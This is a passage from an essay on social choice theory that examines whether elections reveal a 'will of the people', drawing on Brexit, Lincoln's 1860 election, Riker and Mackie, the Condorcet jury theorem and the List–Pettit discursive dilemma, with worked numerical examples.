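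### The Brexit referendum

In June 2016 the United Kingdom voted to leave the European Union by about 17.4 million votes to 16.1 million, or 52 percent to 48. *The Will of the People* (2018), by the political theorist Albert Weale, examines what the government did with this result. That October the prime minister, Theresa May, told her party's conference that people who wanted Parliament to approve the start of the exit process were trying to subvert democracy. In November three High Court judges ruled that the government needed Parliament's approval, and the *Daily Mail* called them "Enemies of the people" on its front page.

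According to Weale, the government equated the will of the people with the referendum result, then equated its own policy with that result, and so concluded that its policy was the will of the people. On this reasoning, an MP who votes against the policy is voting against the people. Appealing to the will of the people therefore gives power to ministers, although it seems to give power to voters.

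The middle step is the weakest, because "Leave" was not a single policy. The country could leave without an agreement or with any of several possible agreements. In an earlier article, *If you believe Brexit is a mistake, you have a democratic duty* (2017), Weale grants that Kenneth May's theorem gives a majority of one some claim to speak for the people. But the theorem assumes two well-defined options, and a majority for "Leave" need not be a majority for any one way of leaving.

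A made-up example shows how much the referendum left undecided. Suppose there are 100 voters and three outcomes, and everyone whose favourite outcome is a form of leaving votes Leave.

| Ranking, best to worst | Electorate 1 | Electorate 2 | Electorate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remain, deal, no deal | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| Deal, no deal, remain | 20 | 20 | 17 |
| Deal, remain, no deal | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| No deal, deal, remain | 32 | 27 | 27 |
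| No deal, remain, deal | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| **Condorcet winner** | **Deal** | **None** | **Remain** |

All three electorates vote to leave by 52 to 48. In the first, a majority prefers a deal to remaining (52 to 48) and to leaving without one (68 to 32), so it is reasonable to say that the majority wants a deal. The second electorate is the same except that five of the people whose first choice is no deal would rather remain than accept a deal. This creates a cycle in which remaining beats a deal by 53 to 47, a deal beats no deal by 68 to 32, and no deal beats remaining by 52 to 48. The third electorate keeps that change, and three of the people whose first choice is a deal would also rather remain than leave without one. Remaining then beats a deal by 53 to 47 and no deal by 51 to 49, although Leave won the referendum.

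Surveys that ask voters to compare the three outcomes in pairs can help to tell such electorates apart, as the Romanian polls did for candidates. But a typical poll of a thousand people has a margin of error of about three points, so it could not reliably separate 51 to 49 from 49 to 51. It would also record opinion after months of argument about what leaving involved, and voters may have thought differently in June 2016.

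The example supports a careful reading of Weale. The referendum left the government free to pick a version of leaving and claim the authority of 17.4 million votes for it. It didn't prove that there was no majority view, since the first electorate has one. Parliament was no more united on the details. In March 2019 the House of Commons voted separately on eight alternatives and rejected them all. But MPs could vote against every option, so those votes don't establish a cycle.

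Weale's remedy was a second referendum between the negotiated terms and remaining, so that voters would face concrete options. In *A Second Brexit Referendum*, Weale rejects the claim that this would insult the sovereign people, arguing that a referendum has only the authority that constitutional rules give it and that in Britain no parliament can bind the next. That may settle whether a second vote was legitimate, but Riker would still have asked who chose the question. In the second electorate, a vote between a deal and remaining keeps the country in the EU, while a vote between no deal and remaining takes it out, so whoever chooses between these two concrete questions also decides the result.

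### Why should a dismissal mean anything?

Riker's doubts about votes for a policy seem to apply equally to votes against an official, since the same voters mark the same ballots and the same sort of rule counts them. In *Democracy and Social Choice* (1986), Jules Coleman and John Ferejohn asked why removing an official should mean anything if votes are meaningless. Suppose an incumbent gets 40 percent of the vote and two challengers get 35 and 25. If everyone who backed a challenger wants the incumbent out, then 60 percent want the incumbent removed, but the incumbent wins under plurality rule. Mackie (2009), in *Plebiscitarianism against democracy*, concludes that Riker's liberalism amounts to the random removal of officials, and that Riker can't justify it without appealing to the public will or public good that he rejects.

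Dowding has a good answer to the charge of randomness. Riker called results arbitrary in the sense that they need not reflect voters' true preferences, but such results can still be quite predictable. The threat of dismissal works as long as bad conduct makes losing more likely, even if some good officials lose and some bad ones survive. If the incumbent in the example takes bribes and a quarter of the 40 percent switch to the stronger challenger, the incumbent loses 45 to 30.

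Cycles weaken this answer somewhat. If a majority would always prefer some rival's programme, whatever the incumbent does, the incumbent may have little reason to behave well. Radcliff (1993), in *Liberalism, Populism, and Collective Choice*, argues that Riker's defence of liberalism ultimately depends on the hope that cycles are uncommon, but Riker thought them almost universal. Dowding suggests that an official facing shifting majorities would still need to please some voters, and that voters can generally tell good politicians from bad ones. The second claim is plausible for bribery and gross incompetence, but much less so for a disputed tax policy.

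### The hundred dice and the ruling class

Ingham objects that the power to remove officials, as Riker describes it, can be worth nothing. Suppose that officials count the votes in an election and then roll a hundred fair dice. The incumbent leaves office only if a challenger has won a majority and every die shows six. It is possible for voters to remove the incumbent, but even after a landslide the chance is 1 in 6¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 6.5 × 10⁷⁷. No incumbent would change a policy because of so small a risk. Yet the rule satisfies Riker's stated requirement, and Riker can't complain that it lets officials ignore the will of the people, since he says no such will exists.

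The obvious repair is to require that any majority be able to guarantee the incumbent's removal. That excludes the dice, so Ingham describes a regime that passes the stricter test. Anyone may stand for office, but only members of one privileged class do. They share an idea of good policy that everybody outside the class rejects in important respects, and none of them cares about holding office except to carry it out. Voters can dismiss the government whenever they like, but they will get another just like it. Riker's theory gives no grounds for calling this democracy defective, however unpopular its policies are.

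I think Riker's best reply is that he was describing how elections restrain real politicians, who mostly want to keep their jobs. Ingham accepts that the regime he describes may be unlikely where normal electoral incentives operate. Schumpeter's definition would help Riker, because candidates who don't care about winning are hardly competing for votes. A Rikerian could require real competition, with ambitious challengers who gain by offering what the incumbent refuses, and neither of Ingham's examples would meet that requirement.

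This reply assumes that voters share some judgements about what counts as misgovernment, since otherwise an ambitious challenger wouldn't know what to offer. Riker allowed that voting could reveal the public interest where there was "substantial unanimity". A preference that everyone shares also raises no difficulty on Arrow's conditions, because the Pareto condition requires the collective ranking to match it. Nearly everyone objects to officials who steal or jail their critics, so defending elections as protection against such officials requires only a limited public will, consisting of what almost all citizens refuse to tolerate. That defence doesn't explain how voters control the many policies on which they disagree, and Riker accepted that they don't.

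Ingham thinks that this concession would make Riker's argument favour the referendums and popular assemblies that he opposed. If it makes no sense to ask whether representatives do what citizens want, then citizens who only elect representatives have no control over policy. Citizens who vote on the laws themselves do have some, even when their preferences form a cycle, because any majority can block a proposal. But the Brexit vote shows how limited this control may be. Citizens chose between remaining in the European Union and leaving it, and ministers and MPs then decided what leaving meant.

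## The view that voting can find a common will

Riker gave up the idea of a public will and looked for another reason to value elections. Two groups of his critics defend the idea. The first takes the public will to be what most people prefer, and holds that majorities usually have a consistent preference, which ordinary voting rules find fairly reliably. The second takes it to be what would serve the common good, and holds that a vote is a judgement about what is good for everyone, so that counting votes is a way of finding the right answer.

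Gerry Mackie's *Democracy Defended* (2003) makes the fullest case that voting can find a common will. Mackie led a forestry workers' cooperative and worked in local politics before starting graduate school in midlife. Mackie recalls in *A long, dark shadow over democratic politics* that someone there who knew a great deal about China said Arrow and Riker had shown democracy to be meaningless, and that China needed a paternalistic dictatorship. Mackie was sure the models were wrong but couldn't yet say how.

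### Should the order of two options depend on a third?

Mackie rejects Arrow's independence condition, under which voters' views of a third option can't affect the group's ranking of two others. His example is a reception for nine people where the caterer will serve only one kind of drink. Five guests come from a business school, and the other four come from either a law school or a theology school.

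| Rank | Business (5) | Law (4) | Theology (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beer | Coffee | Coffee |
| 2 | Coffee | Beer | Water |
| 3 | Water | Water | Tea |
| 4 | Tea | Tea | Milk |
| 5 | Milk | Milk | Pop |
| 6 | Pop | Pop | Beer |

Beer beats coffee by five votes to four when the lawyers come. The count is the same when the theologians come, because they also prefer coffee to beer, so a rule that satisfies Arrow's independence condition must rank the two drinks the same way both times. But the theologians are teetotal, and beer leaves them with nothing to drink. The Borda count reflects this difference, with beer beating coffee by 41 points to 40 when the lawyers come and losing by 25 to 40 when the theologians do. Mackie concludes that a sensible rule may violate Arrow's condition.

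Dowding replies by adding wine, gin, whisky and vodka to the list. The business school ranks these just below beer, and the theologians rank them below everything else. Beer now wins the Borda count by 61 points to 56, although the theologians still can't drink it. The count measures how many options lie between two others on a list, which is a poor guide to how much anyone cares. An organiser who wanted alcohol could lengthen the list on purpose, and the theologians could then protect themselves by falsely ranking beer last. Dowding thinks we sympathise with the theologians because we believe a person's refusal to drink alcohol deserves special protection, however the votes fall, and that this has nothing to do with the general will.

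Mackie's second complaint is that early defenders of Arrow's condition supported it with examples of a different condition. For example, someone who picks beer from three drinks should still pick beer if the caterer drops one of the others. That is a plausible requirement on one person's choices, but Arrow's proof uses a stronger requirement on collective orderings. Mackie also reports that almost all participants in a set of choice experiments rejected Arrow's condition.

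All this makes it reasonable to drop independence, and Arrow's theorem then no longer rules out every method. Riker's question about which method to use remains, though, because head-to-head comparison picks beer on the theologians' rankings and the Borda count picks coffee. Mackie argues in *Is Democracy Impossible* that real voters' rankings resemble one another, and that the reasonable voting rules tend to pick the same winner when rankings are similar.

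### Lincoln's election in 1860

Riker's main historical evidence against such claims was the American presidential election of 1860. Abraham Lincoln, the Republican, won with 39.8 percent of the popular vote. The Democrats had split over slavery. Stephen Douglas, who wanted each territory to vote on slavery, took 29.4 percent, and John Breckinridge, the candidate of the pro-slavery Democrats, took 18.2 percent. John Bell took 12.6 percent for the Constitutional Union party, a group of former Whigs whose platform largely ignored slavery. Mackie (2009) explains in *Unmanipulating the manipulation* that Riker believed that northern Whigs had long tried to split the Democrats by creating a majority cycle, and that Lincoln's election was their greatest success.

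Nobody polled the voters of 1860, so Riker estimated how many of them held each ranking of the four candidates. Tabarrok and Spector (1999), in *Would the Borda Count Have Avoided the Civil War*, set his estimates beside the average guess of thirteen historians of the period. (They had written to a hundred.) The percentages they print for each ranking give these head-to-head results:

| Comparison | Riker's estimates | Historians' average |
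|---|---|---|
| Douglas and Lincoln | Douglas, 53.7 to 46.2 | Douglas, 58.4 to 41.5 |
| Lincoln and Bell | Lincoln, 54.3 to 45.7 | Bell, 51.6 to 48.3 |
| Bell and Douglas | Bell, 51.7 to 48.3 | Douglas, 57.5 to 42.4 |
| Lincoln voters who ranked Bell second | 76 percent | 47 percent |

Breckinridge loses to Lincoln, Douglas and Bell under both Riker's estimates and the historians' average. Riker's estimates produce a cycle, in which Douglas beats Lincoln, Lincoln beats Bell and Bell beats Douglas. Tabarrok and Spector describe these margins as under one percent, but the percentages they give imply larger ones. The historians' average produces no cycle, and Douglas is the Condorcet winner.

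The main disagreement is over the second choices of Lincoln's voters. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *1860 and Electoral Systems* (2008) summarises Mackie's objection that Bell, who got only about 2 percent of the vote in the states Lincoln carried, can hardly have been the second choice of three-quarters of Lincoln's supporters. The objection has some force but isn't conclusive, because a candidate with few first choices can still have many second choices. Begich had the fewest first choices in Alaska and by far the most second choices. Many Republicans were former Whigs, as Bell was, and might have preferred him to any Democrat.

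Riker's best example of a cycle is still fragile because it depends on a guess that 76 percent of Lincoln's voters ranked Bell second. If 71 percent had, and the rest of his estimates were right, Douglas would have beaten every other candidate head to head. On the historians' other estimates, Bell would have been the Condorcet winner if two-thirds or more of Lincoln's voters had ranked him second. Most of the historians' evidence points against a cycle, but there may have been one, since the historians were guessing too.

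Mackie's correction makes it harder to equate the official result with the public will. On both sets of estimates, a majority preferred Douglas to Lincoln, and Tabarrok and Spector calculate that Douglas would have won under the Borda count. Lincoln won because the election was decided by the Electoral College, which gives each state a number of votes, and nearly every state gave all of its votes to its leading candidate. According to Marquette University Law School's *Could Lincoln Have Been Defeated in 1860*, Lincoln would have won the Electoral College by 169 votes to 134 even if the other 60.3 percent of voters had all backed one opponent. So voters may have had a coherent majority preference in 1860 that the official result did not reflect. Any such preference would have been only that of the people allowed to vote, who included no women and almost no Black Americans.

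### How likely are cycles?

Riker and his followers offered about a dozen historical cases of manipulation. Mackie argues that in each one either the manipulation didn't happen or the evidence for it is very weak. Dowding, who defends much of Riker's theory, calls this the finest part of Mackie's book. But Levmore, reviewing the book in *Public Choice Defended*, thinks the US Congress, where Riker found many of his cases, is a poor place to look for cycles. Two fairly disciplined parties limit the options there, and members vote yes or no on one motion at a time, so a cycle in their preferences would seldom be noticed. Levmore expects cycles to be more common in crowded presidential primaries and in families with three strong-minded members.

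Cycles once looked common everywhere because a standard calculation assumed that each voter is equally likely to hold any possible ordering of the options. Under that assumption, the probability of a cycle among three options is 5.6 percent with three voters and about 8.8 percent in a very large electorate, and it is higher with more options. Mackie objects that people live in the same world and have similar needs, so their orderings are bound to be correlated, and that even a slight departure from the assumption makes cycles less likely as the electorate grows.

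That is true if the departure favours one option over the others, since in a large electorate even a slight advantage will decide every comparison. But if the three orderings in Lemieux's war example are each slightly more common than the other three possible orderings, a large electorate is almost certain to have a cycle. Whether a cycle occurs therefore depends on how people's orderings are structured, and not only on the size of the electorate.

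The best-known structure of this kind is single-peaked preferences on one line, the condition in Black's theorem. With three options, this means that nobody ranks the middle option last. The war policies have a natural order, from ending the war, through keeping the present policy, to escalating. A third of the voters in the example rank the middle policy last. If they instead ranked escalating first, the present policy second and ending the war last, the present policy would beat both alternatives by two to one.

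Caplan, who accuses Riker of confusing logical possibility with evidence, writes on Bet On It that much of the later research has found public opinion to be roughly one-dimensional, meaning that a person's position on one issue often predicts their positions on others. If that is right, Black's theorem makes a Condorcet winner likely on many questions, and the mere possibility of a cycle is no reason to doubt that a policy such as the minimum wage is popular.

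However, majorities can still form a cycle when preferences are only roughly single-peaked. Suppose 49 voters rank the war policies escalate, keep, end; another 49 rank them keep, end, escalate; and the last two rank them end, escalate, keep. Ninety-eight of the hundred have single-peaked preferences on the same line. Yet escalating beats keeping by 51 to 49, keeping beats ending by 98 to 2, and ending beats escalating by 51 to 49. This cycle requires two very close majorities, so Caplan's inference is still probably right in most cases. It is least reliable in close contests, where people also argue most about what the public wanted.

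### Stable decisions without stable preferences

Mackie also cites the stable decisions of legislatures and of committees in laboratory experiments as evidence against the theorems about policies with several dimensions. But stable decisions don't show that preferences are coherent because, as Ingham argued, cycles in decisions are different from cycles in preferences.

Ingham doesn't think surveys settle the matter either. Regenwetter and colleagues estimated majority preferences in several large electorates and found no conclusive evidence of cycles, but they studied choices among a few options. Survey respondents can compare four candidates in pairs, but they can't compare every possible budget. Ingham argues that for taxes and spending the theorems are the best evidence available, and that they suggest there is usually no Condorcet winner.

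Mackie's later answer relies on where voting outcomes fall. A policy belongs to what political scientists call the uncovered set if, for every rival, it either beats that rival or beats another policy that does. When many voters' ideal points cluster around a centre, the uncovered set is small and central, and voters who think ahead should choose a policy inside it. Bianco and colleagues (2006) reanalysed the earlier laboratory experiments and found that 93 percent of the outcomes fell inside the uncovered set. Mackie therefore asks a voting rule to treat voters equally and to choose something close to the centre of their preferences.

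Like the yolk, the uncovered set supports claims about a region of policies, such as "the public wants modestly higher spending on schools". It helps little with disputes over who gets what. Mackie accepts that when people are only dividing money, the uncovered set is about as large as the whole range of possibilities. He suggests that legislators avoid instability in such cases partly because they care about fairness.

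Ingham thinks the idea of a government that responds to the majority also has a problem when there is no Condorcet winner. Any complete account of how policy should follow preferences will then have at least one of three faults. It will treat some citizens unequally, sometimes choose a policy that everyone thinks worse than another available one, or sometimes switch from x to y just after people have moved toward preferring x to y. Someone who believes in a public will may reply that these faults are tolerable if the possible results lie close together. That seems right for small differences, but how small a difference is depends on what voters care about. Levmore makes this point about Mackie, who treats a choice between 1 billion and 1.2 billion dollars in aid as unimportant. The extra 200 million matters a great deal to people whose own project will go without it.

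### Can discussion line people up?

Some political theorists hope that discussion can remove cycles. Christian List distinguishes agreement on the best option from agreement on what the disagreement is about. People who talk about the war for a day may still want different policies, but they may all come to see the question as how much force to use. Their preferences would then more likely be single-peaked on the scale from least to most force.

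Researchers have looked for this effect in deliberative polls. Organisers survey a sample of citizens, bring them together to discuss briefing materials in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. Cynthia Farrar and colleagues ran an experiment inside one such poll near New Haven, Connecticut (*Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, 2010). Participants discussed whether to expand an airport and whether towns should share tax revenue. Half discussed the airport first and half discussed revenue first, so that the researchers could separate the effect of discussing an issue from the effects of being invited, reading and meeting people. Ingham accepts the experiment as convincing evidence that discussion brought preferences closer to being single-peaked.

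List, Luskin, Fishkin and McLean (2013) compared participants' rankings before and after discussion in several deliberative polls. They measured the largest share of participants whose rankings are single-peaked on a common line. This share is two thirds in Lemieux's war example and 98 percent in the example with two close majorities. In the polls, the share tended to rise after discussion, and it rose more on issues that people had thought less about beforehand and among participants who seemed to have deliberated well. Agreement about which option was best did not generally increase, so the participants were not simply converging on one view.

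The studies leave the most important case untested. Ingham points out that the New Haven experiment already had a Condorcet winner before anyone discussed anything, so there was no cycle for discussion to remove. Ingham would like to see a test on people whose preferences start out single-peaked over several dimensions at once, such as schools, roads and taxes. Agreeing that all three matter doesn't produce a Condorcet winner. The participants would have to agree that only one matters, or that all three amount to one question, and Ingham sees no obvious reason why discussion would lead them to do so.

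Mackie, who otherwise defends democracy against doubts like Ingham's, is cautious about discussion too. A group might agree to end a failed war until its members explain their reasons. If one is a pacifist and another is a nationalist who wants to send the troops elsewhere, they may trust each other less than before.

### Votes as judgements about the common good

The second defence treats a vote as a judgement about the common good. Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in *The Social Contract* (1762), distinguished the general will, which aims at the common good, from the will of all, which is the sum of private wishes. He argued that citizens voting on a law should ask whether it agrees with the general will, and that those in the minority should conclude that they were mistaken about it.

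On the usual reading of Rousseau, Ingham explains, the general will has a content independent of the vote, so the assembly can get it right or wrong. Some scholars instead take the general will to be whatever general laws an assembly of equal citizens enacts. Cycles don't threaten this second reading, because it doesn't require the laws to match anyone's prior preferences. But on this reading voting doesn't discover a common will, so the defence of voting as a way to find one depends on the usual reading.

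Riker started from a similar view, defining the general will as the objectively correct common interest of the citizens. But Dowding notes that he then argued against a different idea, that an election adds up people's preferences. In 1986 the philosopher Joshua Cohen, and separately Coleman and Ferejohn, pointed out that this argument doesn't refute the original idea. They treat votes as evidence of the general will, much as a jury's verdict is evidence of guilt. Two voting rules that pick different winners are then like two imperfect tests that disagree, and their disagreement doesn't show that there is no general will. Coleman and Ferejohn also allow that votes may only narrow the answer to a range, and that some questions have no correct answer, in which case citizens only need to agree on a convention.

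Mackie thinks this refutes Riker's description of his opponents but not his whole argument. Riker could grant that there is a correct answer and still say that cycles and manipulation prevent voting from finding it. Supporters of the second defence need a reason to trust majorities. Grofman and Feld argued in 1988 that Condorcet had given one in 1785, and that his reason makes sense of what Rousseau wrote.

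### The jury theorem

Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them right. Each of n voters, where n is odd, picks the right answer with probability p, and each voter's chance of being right is unaffected by how the others vote. The probability that the majority is right is the sum, over every number k of correct votes that makes a majority, of the chance of exactly k correct votes:

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

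where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. For three voters this is p³ + 3p²(1 − p). If p is 0.55, the majority is right 57.5 percent of the time, slightly more often than one voter alone.

To see why larger groups do better, add two voters to a group of n = 2m + 1. The newcomers can change the result only if one side leads by a single vote and both of them vote for the other side. They might spoil a correct majority, with probability C(n, m) pᵐ⁺¹(1 − p)ᵐ × (1 − p)². Or they might rescue a wrong one, with probability C(n, m) pᵐ(1 − p)ᵐ⁺¹ × p². Subtracting the first from the second gives

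P(n + 2) − P(n) = C(n, m) [p(1 − p)]ᵐ⁺¹ (2p − 1).

The only factor that can be negative is 2p − 1. Each extra pair of voters therefore helps if p is above one half, makes no difference if p is one half, and hurts if p is below one half.

| Voters | p = 0.55 | p = 0.51 | p = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 51% | 45% |
| 3 | 57.5% | 51.5% | 42.5% |
| 101 | 84% | 58% | 16% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | 74% | under 0.1% |
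| 10,001 | almost 100% | 98% | almost 0% |

With 1,001 voters and p at 0.55, the share of correct votes will typically be within about 1.6 points of 55 percent. The majority would be wrong only if that share fell below 50 percent. A large group can therefore be almost certain to choose correctly even when each member is only slightly more reliable than a coin toss, so Rousseau's outvoted citizen might have good reason to reconsider.

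### Independence and competence

National electorates are far larger than 10,001, so the theorem would make their majorities almost always right if its assumptions held. The hardest assumption to satisfy is that voters judge independently. Suppose 1,001 voters belong to seven groups of 143, and everyone in a group copies its leader. Then there are only seven independent judgements. If each leader has a 55 percent chance of being right, the majority is right 61 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent for 1,001 independent voters with the same chance.

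Shared evidence can do as much damage as copying, even when voters decide separately. Suppose the available news is sound on four questions out of five, giving each voter a 65 percent chance of being right, and misleading on the fifth, where the chance is 15 percent. The average voter is right 55 percent of the time. A large electorate will be right on almost every question where the news is sound and wrong on almost every question where it is misleading, so its accuracy levels off at 80 percent however many people vote. The votes it gets wrong may not be close, so a large majority does not rule out this kind of error.

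The right-hand column of the table shows what happens when voters are slightly worse than chance. Mackie thinks this surely happens some of the time. Voters may share a prejudice, or a technical question may have an answer that looks wrong at first sight. The theorem gives no way to tell which column an electorate is in. Finding out would require checking its past answers against an independent source, and on many political questions people disagree about that source as much as they do about the answer. Mackie notes that both conditions depend partly on institutions, such as public education and a press that a few owners don't control, so supporters of this view have reason to care about much more than how votes are counted.

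### More than two answers

The theorem also assumes two options, which again raises the question of who chose them. List and Goodin proved in 2001 that a version holds for more than two, if each voter is more likely to choose the right option than any other single one. If voters have a 40 percent chance of choosing the right option, and chances of 35 and 25 percent of choosing the two wrong ones, the right one will come first under plurality rule more than 95 percent of the time with 1,001 voters. Most of these voters choose a wrong option, but their votes are split between two. If someone took the least popular option off the ballot and its supporters all moved to the other wrong one, the wrong option would win by about 60 to 40.

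Thinking of votes as judgements gives a way to resolve cycles. If there is a true ordering of the options, a majority cycle must contain at least one mistake. H. P. Young revived Condorcet's idea in 1988 and worked out which ordering is most likely to be true, assuming that voters judge each pair correctly with the same probability above one half. That ordering is the one that agrees with the most individual votes on pairs. In the second of the three imaginary Brexit electorates, which has a cycle, the ordering remain, deal, no deal agrees with 53 + 68 + 48 = 169 votes, more than any other. The next is deal, no deal, remain, with 167. Under Young's method, the 52 to 48 majority for no deal over remaining is the likely error.

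Few people on either side of that referendum would accept this as a reason to remain. Many of them wanted different things, such as control over immigration or the right to work abroad. Their votes weren't estimates of the same quantity, and wanting something different isn't a factual mistake. With a two-vote gap, the method's result also depends heavily on a few voters.

Levmore thinks citizens needn't worry about which kind of question they face, because majority rule is attractive both for combining preferences and for finding right answers. This holds if all voters approach the question in the same way. For example, a county might have to place a hospital in one of two towns, with 55 percent of its people living in the larger one. If everyone tries to judge which site would save more lives, the jury theorem applies, and the majority's choice is good evidence of which site that is. If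 everyone votes for their own town, the majority shows only where more people live, though the ballots would look the same.

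## Whether an electorate can hold a preference as a group

If 55 percent of a county's voters choose the larger town for the hospital, the local paper will probably report that the county wants it there. This is true if it means that most voters chose the larger town. Politicians who appeal to the will of the people usually mean something stronger, that the public is a single thing that wants a particular result. For this to be true, the public would need to have a preference in roughly the way a person does.

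### What a preference does in a person

Many philosophers are functionalists, who define a mental state by its role, meaning its connections with other mental states and with behaviour. Collins and Tan (2024), in *Legislative Intent and Agency*, give the example of someone who intends to eat cake. That person is disposed to put cake in their mouth, believes that they can eat it, and would rather eat it than not. These attitudes depend on others, such as the belief that cake is food, and without them the intention would have no definite content. Under this definition, a mental state doesn't require a brain. A company could therefore have preferences in principle, and so could an electorate, if something about it played the role of a preference.

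A person's preference ranks options. It also lasts beyond the moment, guides their choices in new situations, and fits with their other attitudes well enough that they can act on all of them together.

An election between two options ranks them, but an election with more options usually identifies only a winner. Alaska's August 2022 count placed Peltola first and Palin second, with Begich eliminated, but this was not the electorate's order of preference, since far more ballots ranked Begich above Palin than the reverse. Head-to-head comparisons do give an order of preference in that election, but they cannot give one when there is a majority cycle.

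It is harder to judge whether an electorate's preference persists. Someone who prefers coffee to tea still does while asleep, so a friend can predict their order next week. An election happens on a particular day, though something lasting may lie behind it. Alaskans adopted their voting system in 2020 and kept it by 743 votes in 2024, but the voters were not the same people both times, and a switch by 372 of them in 2024 would have reversed the result. An electorate's preference can also change when nobody has changed their mind, because some voters have died and others have turned eighteen. Companies lose and gain members too, but new employees have to follow existing policies until someone changes them, whereas the voters of 2024 had no duty to uphold the choice made in 2020.

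A preference should also let us predict choices. If someone chooses coffee over tea and hot chocolate, we expect them to choose coffee again when the chocolate runs out. Peltola won Alaska's August 2022 election with Palin in the race, but the ballots show that Begich would have beaten Peltola if Palin had dropped out. So Peltola's victory isn't evidence that Alaskans were disposed to choose Peltola over Begich. Individuals sometimes choose this way too, but then we may reasonably doubt that they have a settled preference.

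### Three voters and a budget

The remaining feature is that a preference fits with its holder's other attitudes. In an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit, three voters decide on taxes, defence spending and other spending. The budget is balanced and must stay balanced, so voting against raising one kind of spending means voting to cut it.

| | Raise taxes? | Raise defence spending? | Raise other spending? |
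|---|---|---|---|
| Voter A | No | Yes | No |
| Voter B | No | No | Yes |
| Voter C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Majority** | **No** | **Yes** | **Yes** |

Three voters each propose a balanced budget. A would increase defence spending by cutting other spending, B would increase other spending by cutting defence, and C would raise taxes to increase both. If they vote on each issue separately, majorities reject higher taxes and approve both spending increases, even though no balanced budget can include all three results. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

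No voter in the example wants something for nothing, though commentators often make that complaint about the public when polls produce a pattern like this. The inconsistency appears only when someone treats the three majorities as the opinions of one person.

The three could avoid the contradiction by voting on whole budgets, but choosing among several options has its own problems, including possible cycles. And in many places voters answer questions one at a time. Alaskans vote separately on each ballot measure, and the majorities on different measures need not be consistent.

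### The List–Pettit theorem

In List and Pettit (2002), *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, the political theorist Christian List and Pettit proved that the difficulty goes beyond majority voting. Arrow's theorem concerns rules for combining orderings, while theirs concerns rules for combining yes-or-no judgements on connected propositions. They asked for a rule that meets these conditions:

- **Universal domain.** The rule works for every combination of judgements that members might hold, provided that each member's own judgements are complete and consistent.
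- **Anonymity.** If two members swap all their judgements, the result stays the same.
- **Systematicity.** The group's judgement on a proposition depends only on the members' judgements on that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.
- **Collective rationality.** The group accepts or rejects every proposition, never contradicts itself, and accepts whatever follows from the propositions it accepts.

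No rule meets all four conditions if a group of two or more people judges two separate claims and a third that connects them, such as the claim that both are true.

The balanced budget connects the three questions in a similar way and shows why the impossibility arises. Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of votes for a claim can matter, so claims with the same number must get the same answer. "Raise defence spending", "raise other spending" and "don't raise taxes" each have two votes out of three, so the group must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, it increases both kinds of spending without raising taxes to pay for them, which leaves a deficit. If it rejects them, it raises taxes and cuts both kinds of spending, which leaves a surplus.

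The same thing can happen in larger groups. Suppose 1,001 voters include 500 who would raise everything and 499 who would cut everything, taxes included, plus one voter like A and one like B. Each of the three claims then has 501 votes. If a group has an even number of members, and half would raise everything while half would cut everything, "raise taxes" and "don't raise taxes" have equal support, so the rule must accept both or neither.

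As with Arrow's theorem, one set of opinions is enough to make a rule fail, and the proof doesn't show how often such sets occur. List later found a condition that rules them out. Suppose an odd number of people can stand in a line so that, on every question, those who say yes are all at one end and those who say no are all at the other. The majority then agrees with the person in the middle on every question, so its opinions are consistent because that person's are. A, B and C can't stand in such a line, because whoever is in the middle differs from both neighbours on one question. A would differ on other spending, B on defence and C on taxes.

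### Groups that keep their views consistent

List and Pettit concluded that a group can still have consistent views if it gives up systematicity. As Collins and Tan summarise the recommendation, the group should let its view on one proposition depend on its views on related propositions, instead of only on what members think about that proposition. The three voters could, for example, vote on two of the questions and work out the third from the results.

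| Questions they vote on | Result | What the balanced budget then requires |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes and defence | No tax rise, more defence | Cut other spending (A's budget) |
| Taxes and other spending | No tax rise, more other spending | Cut defence (B's budget) |
| Defence and other spending | More of both | Raise taxes (C's budget) |

All three procedures produce a workable budget, but each settles the last question against the wishes of two out of three voters. Whoever chooses which question comes last therefore has a form of agenda control.

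Another solution is to let the group leave some questions open. Suppose it accepts a claim only when more than two thirds of its members do. It can then never accept both spending increases and no tax rise. If more than two thirds backed each of the three claims, support would total more than 200 percent of the membership, so at least one person would have to back all three, and nobody with consistent views does. The drawback is that the group may hold very few views. With A, B and C, no claim has the support of more than two thirds, so the group has no view on anything.

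In a later book, List and Pettit argue that a group can be an agent if it organises itself to keep its attitudes consistent and to act on them. Their theory covers courts, corporations and states. Every group attitude results from something that individuals did, so the theory doesn't require a group mind separate from the members. But a group's attitude need not match what most members think. If members of a political party vote for two spending increases and then have to publish a budget that adds up, the party is in favour of higher taxes, although most of its members are not.

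This is a problem for anyone who wants the people to be this sort of agent. Politicians usually appeal to the will of the people because they think it is what most people want. But a group that adopts its majority's view on every question may end up with inconsistent views, and to stay consistent it may have to reject the majority's view on some question. So even if the people were a group agent, their will might not be the majority's.

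One reply is that this standard is too high, since human beings are inconsistent too. The linguist Timothy Grinsell points out that one person can have cyclical judgements when a word such as "healthy" or "nice" depends on several criteria, yet others still attribute intentions to that person. Collins and Tan likewise ask only that an agent tend toward coherence, at least sometimes and to some extent, because no human adult would pass a stricter test. This is a good reply to the claim that a group with a possible cycle can't have a preference. But it doesn't help electorates much, because they lack the tendency toward coherence. A person who notices that they have made two incompatible promises can decide which to break. If voters approve two spending measures and reject the tax to pay for them, somebody else has to notice the conflict and decide what to give up.

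Parties, parliaments and states have people and procedures for reviewing their decisions. A party's conference or leadership can rewrite an inconsistent platform. A parliament can amend last year's law, and a state has courts to settle conflicts between its laws. A state also keeps its debts and treaties when the government changes. An electorate, considered apart from the state, has no standing procedure for reviewing its decisions. It usually can't choose the questions it votes on, and it stops operating when the polls close.

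An election can still be part of how a state makes a decision. Collins and Tan compare ways a university might settle its political position, including a senate vote, a committee's consensus and a decree from the vice-chancellor. The university's position is the outcome of whichever procedure it has adopted. Similarly, "Alaska chose Peltola" can be literally true if "Alaska" means the state. But this gives the result no special connection to what most Alaskans wanted, since a vice-chancellor's decree would be the university's position just as much as the outcome of a senate vote would.

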